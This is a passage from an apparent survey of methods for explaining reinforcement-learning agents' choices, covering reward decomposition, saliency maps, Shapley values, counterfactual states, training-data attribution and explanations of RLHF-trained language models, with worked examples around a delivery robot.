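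They compared the methods in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the true value of every part of the score. Their procedure got the parts almost exactly right, but the earlier method was far off. When the agent trained by the earlier method was directly below the treasure, it kept driving into a wall instead of moving up to collect it. The parts showed that the score for every move that didn't end the game included gold that the agent could supposedly fetch later, in addition to the treasure. This explained the choice correctly, because the imaginary gold did raise the score, but it was a wrong prediction of what the agent would do.

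The parts also revealed a problem in Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing. Its designers added "shaping" rewards to guide learning, such as points for slowing down or approaching the landing pad. Two of the trained agents landed safely, but their decisions depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards. Even close to the ground, the penalty for crashing had little effect on their choices.

In the agent trained by the earlier method, some parts of the score that could only be penalties had huge positive values, an error that a single total would have hidden. The researchers traced it to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, the optimiser had produced small positive values, which fed into later updates and grew.

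These examples show that reward decomposition can help experts find faults, though the researchers chose them as illustrations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) classifies reward decomposition as intrinsic because the parts belong to the agent's own decision model. The paper also tested such explanations with people.

That is less clear for actor-critic agents, to which MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended the approach. In these agents, one network chooses the actions and another, the critic, scores them. The critic normally affects the choice only through training, though the parts of its score can help developers improve the design.

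### Which parts are enough?

A person can take in three parts at a glance, but not thirty. The usual way to shorten the list is to give a minimal sufficient explanation. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) developed this idea in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* for a program that recommends university courses.

They write the value of the best action as a sum of terms $t_i = \lambda_i r_i$. Here $r_i$ is the reward for some situation, such as completing the degree requirements, and $\lambda_i$ is how often the program expects that situation to occur. An explanation that lists the first $k$ terms is sufficient if the action would still be best with every other reward at its lowest possible value:

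$$\sum_{i \le k} t_i + \sum_{i > k} \lambda_i\, r_i^{\min} > Q(s,a') \quad \text{for every other action } a'$$

An explanation is minimal if no shorter list of terms would suffice. Of 182 course recommendations, 134 needed one of the four possible terms and 48 needed two. Khan and colleagues also generated 382 explanations for a program that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. None needed more than six of the 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

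These explanations justify choosing A over every alternative. Students who tried the course program often wanted to know why A was better than a particular alternative, B, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same terms for B.

Juozapaitis and colleagues build the foil into the definition. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between A and B in part $c$, and $d$ the sum of A's disadvantages. The explanation is the smallest set $M$ of advantages that outweighs them:

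$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

To find it, the program adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. For the road, $d$ is 5 and getting stuck alone contributes 6, so the robot can answer "because I might get stuck on the bridge". The program can also list the disadvantages that make this advantage necessary, here only the time. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for radio systems, still presents both the reward differences and this shorter form.

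Khan and colleagues' older definition is stricter because it assumes the worst for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the robot's slowest possible trip takes 12 minutes. If the explanation leaves out time and noise, the road scores −12 − 1 = −13. This is below the bridge's −11, so the explanation has to mention the road's time, even though time counts against the road. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that an explanation should use the values the agent predicted, since the agent's preferences depend on those.

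Both versions depend on how the designer divides the reward. If the robot has separate parts for getting stuck in ice and getting stuck in wind, each worth 3, neither alone outweighs the 5 minutes, so the explanation needs both. If the designer instead counts getting stuck as lost time, the road scores −9 for delay and the bridge −10. The road is then better in every part, and the explanation no longer shows the trade-off between speed and risk.

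*TalkToAgent* (2025) automates this step by having a language model rewrite the reward code so that it returns separate parts. This saves work, but whether "getting stuck" is one of those parts then depends on the language model.

A developer can also test whether a part made the difference. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each part by an adjustable number, normally 1, before adding them up. Setting the number for getting stuck to 0 would give the bridge −5 and the road −9, so the robot would cross. The method is mainly for controlling behaviour, and developers can change the numbers even after training. However, the remaining scores are still based on the policy that the robot learned when getting stuck mattered.

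### Explaining a trade-off in ordinary units

A score of −6 for getting stuck could mean a 10% chance of losing 60 points or a certain loss of 6. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) avoids this ambiguity by keeping each objective in its own units. In its main example, a robot crossing a building tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of people's way. The robot chooses its route by a weighted sum of these objectives, but the explanation gives the time in minutes, the expected number of collisions, and the number of places the robot would intrude on.

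The program finds the alternatives itself. For each objective, it looks for policies that do better by at least a chosen amount, then picks the one that scores best under the robot's own weights. It considers only Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. If the required improvement is tiny, the alternative may be almost the same as the original policy, so the program can aim for a larger improvement without requiring it.

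A template turns the comparison into text. The delivery robot could answer: "I could arrive 5 minutes sooner by taking the bridge. However, this would add a 10% chance of getting stuck, and more noise. I decided against it because the time saved is not worth the extra risk and noise." If an objective can't be improved, the robot answers that it already has the best value for it.

Because the program works out a whole new policy, it judges the alternative by its best continuation, as a planner does. But it needs a model with the probabilities of all outcomes, which many learning agents lack. And "not worth it" only reflects the weights, so it doesn't explain why 5 minutes matter less than a 10% risk.

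### When the reward has no parts

Some rewards can't be split into meaningful parts. A strategy game may give 1 point for winning and 0 for losing. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, the agent gets 1 point for every step until it fails. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) describes the agent's future instead of its reward.

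The designer first chooses features that the program can measure at each step, such as damage to a base. One neural network then predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes an action and follows its usual policy afterwards. Each prediction works like a Q-value, with a feature in place of the reward. A second network, the combining function $C$, turns the list of predictions $Q_F$ into a score:

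$$Q(s,a) = C\big(Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the parts of the reward and $C$ adds them up.

The combining function receives only the predictions, so if A and B have different scores, their predictions must differ too. This makes the explanation faithful to the agent's choice, unlike one based on separate predictions. It doesn't show how the first network produced the predictions, for example which parts of a camera image they came from.

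Training is circular. The predictions are about the agent's policy, the policy depends on the scores, and the scores depend on the predictions. Lin and colleagues handle this by keeping a frozen copy of both networks:

1. The agent acts, usually taking the action with the best score but sometimes a random one. It stores each step with its reward and features.
2. For a random batch of stored steps, the frozen copy picks the best action in the next state.
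3. The program adjusts the first network towards the features from that step plus the frozen copy's discounted predictions for the next action.
4. It adjusts the combining function towards the reward from that step plus the frozen copy's discounted score for the next action.
5. Every so often, it updates the frozen copy.

For a version with tables instead of neural networks, they proved that the policy converges to the best one and that the predictions become as accurate as required. The proof assumes that the frozen copy stays fixed for long enough and that the features are rich enough, which roughly means that any two actions with the same predictions must have the same correct score. Suppose the delivery robot's only features are driving time and noise. If it predicts the same time and noise for an icy bridge and a dry one, it can't score them differently, however long it trains.

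### Dividing the preference among the features

The combining function is a neural network, so the effect of an extra minute on the score may depend on the other predictions. In a weighted sum, by comparison, each feature's contribution would be its weight times the difference between its predictions for A and B. To handle the neural network, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output compared with a baseline. They take the predictions for B as the baseline.

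Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the lists of predictions for A and B. The method moves in a straight line from $x_B$ to $x_A$ and averages how strongly the score responds to feature $i$ along the way:

$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_B + \alpha(x_A - x_B)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the line covered so far. The feature's contribution is $\theta_i$ times the difference in its prediction.

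Suppose the delivery robot loses 20 points for each minute of the planned trip if it gets stuck. For a planned trip of $t$ minutes with a chance $p$ of getting stuck, the score is $-t - 20tp$. The road scores −9, and the bridge scores −4 − 20 × 4 × 0.1 = −12, so the road leads by 3.

- **Time:** along the line, the average chance of getting stuck is 0.05, so an extra minute costs 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2 on average. The road's 5 extra minutes contribute −10.
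- **Getting stuck:** the average time is 6.5 minutes, so removing a 10% chance contributes 20 × 6.5 × 0.1 = +13.

The contributions add up to 3, the whole of the road's lead. They always do, and the proof is short. Let $g(\alpha)$ be the score at a point on the line. At the ends, $g(1) - g(0)$ is exactly $Q(s,A) - Q(s,B)$. This also equals the integral of the slope of $g$, and by the chain rule that slope is the sum of the slopes for each feature times the difference in that feature. Therefore

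$$Q(s,A) - Q(s,B) = \sum_i \theta_i\,(x_{A,i} - x_{B,i})$$

Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property "sound". Their program approximates the integral in 30 steps, so the sum is very close but not exact. The program can then use the contributions to find a minimal sufficient explanation, as before.

The preference can be soundly divided in more than one way. If we change the time first and then the risk, time contributes −15 and risk +18. In the opposite order, time contributes −5 and risk +8. Each pair also adds up to 3. The straight line is a reasonable convention, but the −10 it gives for time depends on imaginary trips, such as one that takes 6.5 minutes with a 5% chance of getting stuck.

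### What the predictions revealed

Lin and colleagues tested their agents on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War, a game they built in StarCraft 2. In Tug of War, two players buy military buildings in a top and a bottom lane and try to destroy each other's bases.

Some explanations matched common sense. When the lander was falling fast and rotating clockwise, the agent preferred the main engine to the left one, which would have worsened the rotation. The prediction about landing was enough to explain this preference.

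Other explanations exposed flaws in the agent. When the cart was near the right edge of its track and moving right, the agent pushed it left, and the explanation rightly cited the cart's position. The researchers then tried the mirror image, with the cart about to run off the left edge. The agent pushed left again, and the explanation cited the angle of the pole instead, so the agent was paying too little attention to the left edge. The researchers suspect that it had rarely been in such a situation during training.

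In one Tug of War game, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and could afford to defend against it, but it bought very little there and lost. It had correctly predicted that buying more would protect the bottom lane, but the damage it expected to inflict later in the top lane outweighed this. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent was "planning" to save money for the top lane. This interpretation is plausible, but the explanation shows only the predicted damage. They also found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, which the explanation couldn't show by itself.

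The predictions can be wrong too. A version of the agent with 131 features sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving units. An explanation that cites such a prediction is still faithful, since the agent did use it, but would mislead anyone who took the prediction as a forecast.

Being able to explain their actions didn't make the agents play worse. Lin and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times and compared them with standard deep Q-networks, neural networks that learn Q-values directly. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, they found no significant difference in performance by the end of training. In Tug of War, the version with 17 features won almost every game and was more stable than the standard networks.

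Another network with the same narrow 17-number layer but no training to predict the features consistently failed to learn. Well-chosen features can therefore help an agent learn. But these were simulated games in which the researchers could measure any feature, and in a less controlled task the features might leave out something the agent needs.

### Simulating A and B afterwards

The remaining methods describe events that follow each action. Saulières counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcomes. Of these, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards.

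One approach is to wait for a question and then simulate both options. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, allow foils that last for several steps, such as "move right until you hit a wall and then move up". This avoids the problem of taking B once and immediately going back to the usual policy. Their method has four steps:

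1. Add a bonus to the Q-values of the actions named in the question. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the current state, so the agent gradually goes back to its usual policy.
2. Use a model of the environment to simulate the usual policy and the altered one.
3. Translate the simulated states into terms people understand, such as "next to a trap".
4. Report the consequences that differ.

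The agent needs no special training, but the method must have or learn a model of the environment. It also normally follows only the most likely course of events. For the delivery robot, nothing goes wrong on 90% of bridge trips, so the explanation would compare a 4-minute crossing with a 9-minute drive and leave out the reason for the choice. Van der Waa and colleagues note that a program could track several possible outcomes instead.

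Lin and colleagues object that these explanations aren't sound, because the simulation isn't part of the calculation that produced the agent's preference. If the agent overestimates the danger of the bridge, an accurate simulation will show a safe crossing, which doesn't explain why the agent avoided it.

### Recording what the agent expects

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, avoid this problem by recording the agent's expectations during training. Beside each Q-value, the program keeps a "belief map" $H(s,a)$, which estimates how often the agent will visit each state and take each action there. It updates the map whenever it updates the Q-value:

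$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[1_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\big]$$

The term $1_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state and action. The map is in effect a reward decomposition with a separate part for every state-action pair. Multiplying the expected visits to each pair by that pair's reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. This holds throughout training, because the map and the Q-values both start at zero and change by the same rule.

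The map therefore includes the agent's mistakes. In a simplified game of blackjack, Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of past games. The agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21. A simulation with fresh cards would show the real chance, which wouldn't explain why the agent stopped.

They also argue that no method applied after training could recover these expectations. Their proof uses a task in which two routes both earn 2 points. The Q-value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so the score alone isn't enough to identify the route. Their conclusion is broader than the proof, because the proof covers only tasks with several equally good policies, and a method such as simulation can also use the agent's later choices.

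Belief maps are practical mainly for small problems. Taxi, a standard exercise in which an agent collects and delivers a passenger, has 500 states and 6 actions, which make 3,000 combinations. A full set of maps needs 3,000 numbers for each combination, or 9 million. Neural networks can approximate the maps, but the approximations no longer match the Q-values exactly. Yau and colleagues warn that someone could then attribute the wrong intention to the agent and make a harmful "correction".

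### When will each outcome happen?

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show their order. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) instead predict the chance of each event at each future step. For the robot on the bridge, the −6 could become "a 10% chance of getting stuck in the second minute".

The program first learns the expected total of an outcome over the next step, the next two steps, and so on up to a limit. It then subtracts each total from the next one to predict the outcome at a single step. This needs no model of the environment, and the program can use data from a more exploratory policy to learn about actions that the agent rarely chooses.

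The method was tested on a version of Taxi with limited fuel and random traffic delays. With 10 units of fuel, the agent would probably collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and collect the passenger from about step 18. In another situation, the agent moved south rather than east. If it went south, it would probably collect the passenger at step 2 and finish at step 7, but it had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it went east, it would refuel first. The overall risk of running out of fuel was similar for both, so the main reason for going south was the shorter trip.

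Ruggeri and colleagues train these predictors after the agent has learned its policy, so they predict what the policy will lead to, which may differ from what the agent's own scores assumed. Compared with exact calculations, the predictions had very small average errors. The largest errors were more serious, and in five of the six kinds of event they were larger for actions the agent wouldn't choose. For the chance of delivering the passenger at a given step, the largest error averaged 0.12 for chosen actions and 0.44 for the others. For the chance of making a move, it averaged 0.28 and 0.78. The forecast for B can therefore sometimes be badly wrong even when the forecast for A is good.

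## Which observations and which training experience led to the choice?

Many neural-network agents have neither the readable score components nor the inspectable predictions described in the last section. Researchers can still trace these agents' choices to the parts of the input that influenced them or to the training experience that shaped the network.

### Mapping what influenced the network

A saliency map is a copy of the agent's input image in which brighter areas had more influence on its output. One way to compute the map is with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Gradients are fast to compute, but these pixel changes usually don't correspond to anything that could happen in the scene, and the maps can be hard to read.

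The other way is to damage part of the image and see what happens. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for agents that play Atari video games:

1. Blur a small area of the image, so that the position of a ball, for example, becomes uncertain.
2. Run the network on the blurred image and record its raw scores for all the actions.
3. Measure how far the scores have moved from the original ones.
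4. Repeat this across the image, and colour each area by the result.

If $I$ is the original image, $I'$ the blurred one and $\pi_u$ the list of raw scores, the brightness of an area is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

The researchers tested the maps on agents whose habits they already knew. They added pixels to the top of the screen that showed an expert's next move, and trained agents to copy the expert. A control group saw random pixels there instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps highlighted those pixels only for the agents given hints. Of 31 students who compared one agent of each kind, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust after watching plain videos, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps.

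### Putting B into the map

A map for A alone can't explain why the agent chose A rather than B, because part of the image may affect both actions' scores equally, or only B's. Suppose the delivery robot's network scores the road −9 and the bridge −11, and its input image shows a battery gauge and the striped barrier beside the bridge.

| What the program covers | Road | Bridge | Change in the road's score | Change in the road's lead |
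|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9 | −11 | | |
| Battery gauge | −14 | −16 | 5 | 0 |
| Striped barrier | −9 | −4 | 0 | 7 |

A map for the road alone would highlight the gauge, which has no effect on the choice of route, and miss the barrier, which decides it. The formula by Greydanus and colleagues combines the changes for all actions, so it would highlight both. To answer the contrastive question, the program can score each area by how much covering it reduces A's lead over B:

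$$S_{A/B} = \big[Q(s,A) - Q(s,B)\big] - \big[Q(s',A) - Q(s',B)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the original input and $s'$ the input with that area covered.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed a different correction, called SARFA. It first converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much A's share falls when the program changes one feature. Call this fall $\Delta p$. It then checks whether the change also reshuffles the other actions among themselves. If $D$ measures that reshuffling (it is 0 when their relative shares stay the same), the feature's score is

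$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score is high only if the feature matters to A in particular and does little to the balance among the other actions.

In one chess position, the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes every move look worse, so earlier methods highlighted it, although it plays no part in the trap. The SARFA method gives it a low score because removing it worsens all the moves about equally.

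But SARFA compares A with all the alternatives together, so it can miss what explains the choice of A over a particular one. In the same position, removing a black pawn on c6 would improve a different bishop move, to b4, without affecting the move to b6. Puri and colleagues therefore treat the pawn as irrelevant. But the pawn is a large part of the answer to "Why b6 rather than b4?", and the difference in leads would identify it.

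They also gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, 41% with maps made by the blurring method, and 25% with maps based on the change in A's score alone. The paper describes this last kind as slightly better than no map, but its own figures show it was far worse. The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen map can mislead people, but weaker evidence that SARFA's maps are faithful, because a map could help players by highlighting the right pieces even if Stockfish's choice didn't depend on them.

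### Testing what people read into the maps

When an area of a saliency map is bright, people usually go on to say what the agent is doing with that area. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims in 11 papers, only three of them backed by further evidence. They tested three claims of their own by changing the game itself and computing new maps.

- **Aiming at tunnels.** In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the brightness should have moved with the gap. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.
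- **Using the score as a guide.** In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected different rewards, usually because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27.
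- **Watching nearby enemies.** Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close. Over 1,000 frames there was no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

These results cast more doubt on the explanations people drew from the saliency maps than on the maps themselves. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the network depended on the displayed score, since altering the score changed how well the agent played. But the map couldn't show how the network used the score. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them.

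Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested the maps more directly, comparing five methods on 1,000 situations from each of four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the layer that produces the action scores. A faithful map should change a lot. The blurring method's map changed little when they randomised the action-score layer, but it changed much more once they replaced the method's formula with one that measures only the chosen action, so counting all the actions was a fault in practice as well as in theory.

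Second, they covered the whole image and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with those the map rated highest. With a good map, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. When they covered the image in black, SARFA was the best of the five methods at this in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.7, against 0.15 for the blurring method and 0.06 for a random map. When they covered the image with random noise instead, SARFA did worse than the random map in Pac-Man, and in two other games the random map narrowly beat all five methods. Using noise to make SARFA's maps fixed this but ruined its results with black.

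A map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change in its input, and another kind may produce a different map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of maps for breast scans, notes that tests that alter parts of an image still depend on how large those parts are and what replaces them.

### Sharing the credit among observations

Covering one thing at a time can also miss the effect of several things together. If two signs each show that the bridge is closed, covering only one of them doesn't change the robot's choice. Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination. They come from game theory, where they divide credit among players who achieve something together. Each player's share is the average of what they add over all the orders in which the players could join.

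*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each party's Shapley value is one third, despite the difference in size.

To explain an agent, they treat the features it observes as the players. They define the value of any set of features $C$ as the average probability that the agent takes action $a$, over the situations it encounters that match the current one on those features.

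$$v_a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S^C = s^C\big]$$

Suppose the delivery robot observes only whether the deadline is near and whether there is a barrier, and all four combinations are equally common. When the deadline is near, it takes the road if there is a barrier and the bridge if there isn't. When the deadline is not near, it waits 80% of the time and chooses a route by the same rule the other 20%. Today the deadline is near and there is a barrier, so it takes the road.

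| What we know about today | Chance of road | Chance of bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The deadline is near | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| There is a barrier | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

If we learn about the deadline first, it adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the chance that the agent takes the road. If we learn about it second, it adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The deadline's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.3. The barrier's, calculated the same way, is 0.4. The two values add up to 0.7, which is the whole rise from 0.3 to 1.

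For the bridge, the same calculation gives the deadline +0.1 and the barrier −0.4. Shapley values are linear, so we can subtract the bridge's values from the road's to explain the difference between the two actions. The deadline then contributes 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to "road rather than bridge", and the barrier contributes 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. The deadline accounts for 43% of the answer to "Why the road?" but only 20% of the answer to "Why the road rather than the bridge?", because much of its effect is to stop the robot waiting.

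Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes. If the bridge is in fact open and quicker, seeing the barrier makes the robot more likely to take the road but worsens its outcome. The barrier would then have a positive Shapley value for the behaviour and a negative one for the outcome. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values often failed to distinguish clearly between behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

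This division of credit is fair in a precise mathematical sense, but it doesn't always reflect what the network uses. Suppose a warning sign always stands beside the barrier, and the network ignores the sign. The sign then predicts the network's output as well as the barrier does, so the two receive equal credit. Covering the sign in the image would show that it has no effect, but would also create a scene that never appeared in training.

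Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the action probabilities when some features are hidden, and another to output the Shapley values for any state directly. They prove that the method gives exact values if both networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. In practice, training usually falls short of that, so the user gets a network's estimate of how much each feature influenced the agent's choice.

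### Finding a situation in which the agent picks B

A counterfactual state is a slightly changed situation in which the agent picks B. It shows what would have changed the decision, which a list of influences does not. The program searches for a state that is close to the real situation, so that the difference is informative. The state should also be realistic, which rules out a picture with half a barrier. Some researchers also want it to be reachable, meaning that the agent could get there from the real situation in a few likely steps.

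In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared four search methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages, and observes 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The first method, GANterfactual-RL, trains a neural network to turn a situation into a similar one in which the agent acts differently. The other three, all versions of RACCER, search through situations that the simulator can produce. The basic version tries sequences of future actions with a tree search. RACCER-Advance does so with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and varies them, and RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm to look for different past actions.

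| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 s, after about 50,000 s of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

All four found an answer for 99% of the 100 situations tested. That figure overstates their success, because Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action. If the agent moved six bikes from one station to another, a situation in which it would move five counted as a success. Someone asking about a specific B might wait longer or get no answer.

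Even the best result for closeness, 31%, means that about 12 of the 38 features differ, and the user has to guess which of them mattered. The plausibility test checked only that the numbers of bikes held, lent and missing at each station were within its capacity, and nearly a fifth of the generated situations failed even that. The researchers didn't test whether the answers helped anyone.

### Tracing a choice to training runs

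If the robot avoids barriers because they marked closed bridges in training, the next question is how anyone could find that out.

The most direct test is to remove part of the training data and train again. Deshmukh and colleagues did this for agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded runs. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a study that set out to reproduce their work, describes the procedure:

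1. Convert each run into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Group similar runs into clusters.
3. For each cluster, train a new agent on all the data except that cluster.
4. Compare what the new agents do with what the original did in the situation in question.
5. Attribute the choice to a cluster whose removal changes the action a lot but the data as a whole only a little.

For a contrastive question, it would make sense to look for a cluster whose removal makes the agent choose B specifically, not just something other than A. If the robot crosses the bridge when trained without the closed-bridge runs, that is fairly strong evidence that its preference came from those runs. It isn't proof, because two agents trained on identical data can also differ by chance when a decision is close.

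*Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out that the clusters can be hard to interpret. A long run may also contain several kinds of behaviour, only one of which is relevant. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) therefore cut the runs into shorter segments, group these into recurring behaviours, and train a small imitator of each. They then match the agent's action to the behaviour whose imitator fits it. The result is easier to interpret, but it shows what the action resembles in the data, which isn't necessarily what caused it.

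Neither approach suits an agent that gathers its own experience, because removing an early run would change everything the agent went on to do. Hu and colleagues (2025) instead examine one round of training at a time. They calculate the direction in which each recorded step pushed the network's weights, and compare it with the direction that would make the action more likely. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $f$ for the (logarithm of the) action's probability and $L$ for the training objective, the influence of record $z_i$ is

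$$I_i = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z_i) \big\rangle$$

The result is positive if the two directions broadly agree. But it covers only the current round, so a step would get no credit for leading the robot to explore the far bank and learn about it later.

For agents built on language models, the cause may also be an earlier event in the same task, such as a misleading search result. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) treats finding the cause as a ranking problem, in which a method orders the messages, tool results and stored memories by how much they contributed to the agent's behaviour.

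### Why does the agent keep choosing A?

Sometimes a pattern of choices needs explaining even though no single choice does. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Playing the song once is fine, so explaining one of those choices wouldn't help.

They define a behaviour as any function $m(\pi)$ that takes the agent's policy and returns a number, with higher numbers for stronger tendencies. "Why does the agent do this?" then becomes "Why is $m(\pi)$ high?" For a preference between two actions in a situation $o$, the measure is

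$$m(\pi) = \pi(A \mid o) - \pi(B \mid o)$$

Averaging this over a few hundred recorded mornings would measure how strongly the delivery robot favours the road in general. A second form of question compares the same action in two situations, as in "Why did it take the road today but not yesterday?"

The measure depends only on the action probabilities, so a program can calculate it without running the agent, and can also calculate how changing each weight in the network would affect it. Rachum and colleagues explain how three existing methods could use the measure. Hu and colleagues' method could find the training records that strengthened the tendency, Shapley values could divide the tendency among the observations, and a third method could find the smallest change to the policy that would weaken it. Rachum and colleagues haven't yet built any of these applications.

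They do show how to measure a behaviour in a motorway simulator that rewards a car for speed and penalises collisions. They picked six scenes in which the car crashed two steps after speeding up or changing lanes, and defined the behaviour as the average probability of making those moves. The car first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right. After about four million steps of training it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. They found that explanation by looking at the rewards during training, so the example doesn't show that the new approach can find explanations by itself.

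The measure depends heavily on the choice of scenes. A measure of overtaking based on a car 20 metres ahead would give a low score to an agent that tends to pull out at 10 metres. The network may also behave erratically in scenes it does not normally reach, which would distort the measure.

### From a language model's answer to people's preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, try to find the comparisons that led to a bad answer.

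They take the list of numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score, and call it $\phi$. For each comparison, they subtract the list for the rejected answer from the list for the preferred one. Then they add comparisons to a set, nearest first, until a weighted average of the differences reproduces the bad answer's own list:

$$\phi(\text{bad answer}) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\big[\phi(\text{preferred}_i) - \phi(\text{rejected}_i)\big]$$

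The weights $\omega_i$ are between 0 and 1 and add to 1. If no weighted average matches exactly, the program searches for the closest one. Because the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\phi$, an exact match also accounts for the answer's reward.

To check the explanations, Liu and colleagues reversed the reward model's training on the comparisons they had found. They then retrained the language model on the prompts it had answered badly, while keeping its behaviour on the other prompts close to the original. They used three fairly small models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, for dialogue and summarising. Automatic judges preferred the new answers to the old ones 69% to 81% of the time on the prompts the model had answered badly. They did so 62% to 79% of the time across all the test prompts used for this check, so the correction may have slightly harmed some answers that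 were already good.

Liu and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the explanations are correct. This evidence is indirect, because the procedure also gives the model extra training on the prompts where it did badly, which might help even if some of the comparisons were the wrong ones. The method also explains only why the bad answer scored well. If a better answer would have scored just as well, the comparisons the method finds don't explain why the model gave the bad one.

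## Can a simpler model built afterwards answer for the agent?

A saliency map can show that the barrier affected the robot's choice, but it doesn't give a rule or a reason in words. To get one, researchers can build a second, simpler model, called a surrogate model, and take the answer from that. It may chart what the agent's actions lead to, copy the agent's choices, or describe in the user's own terms when an action fails and what it costs. Models that copy the agent's choices are often decision trees. Half of the 34 works that Saulières lists under surrogate models of policies produce one.

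### Following an action to its rewards

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, start from a causal graph of the task, which a person has to draw. Their main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent can take four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train marines and attack. Each node in the graph is a quantity, such as the number of barracks, and each arrow means that one quantity affects another.

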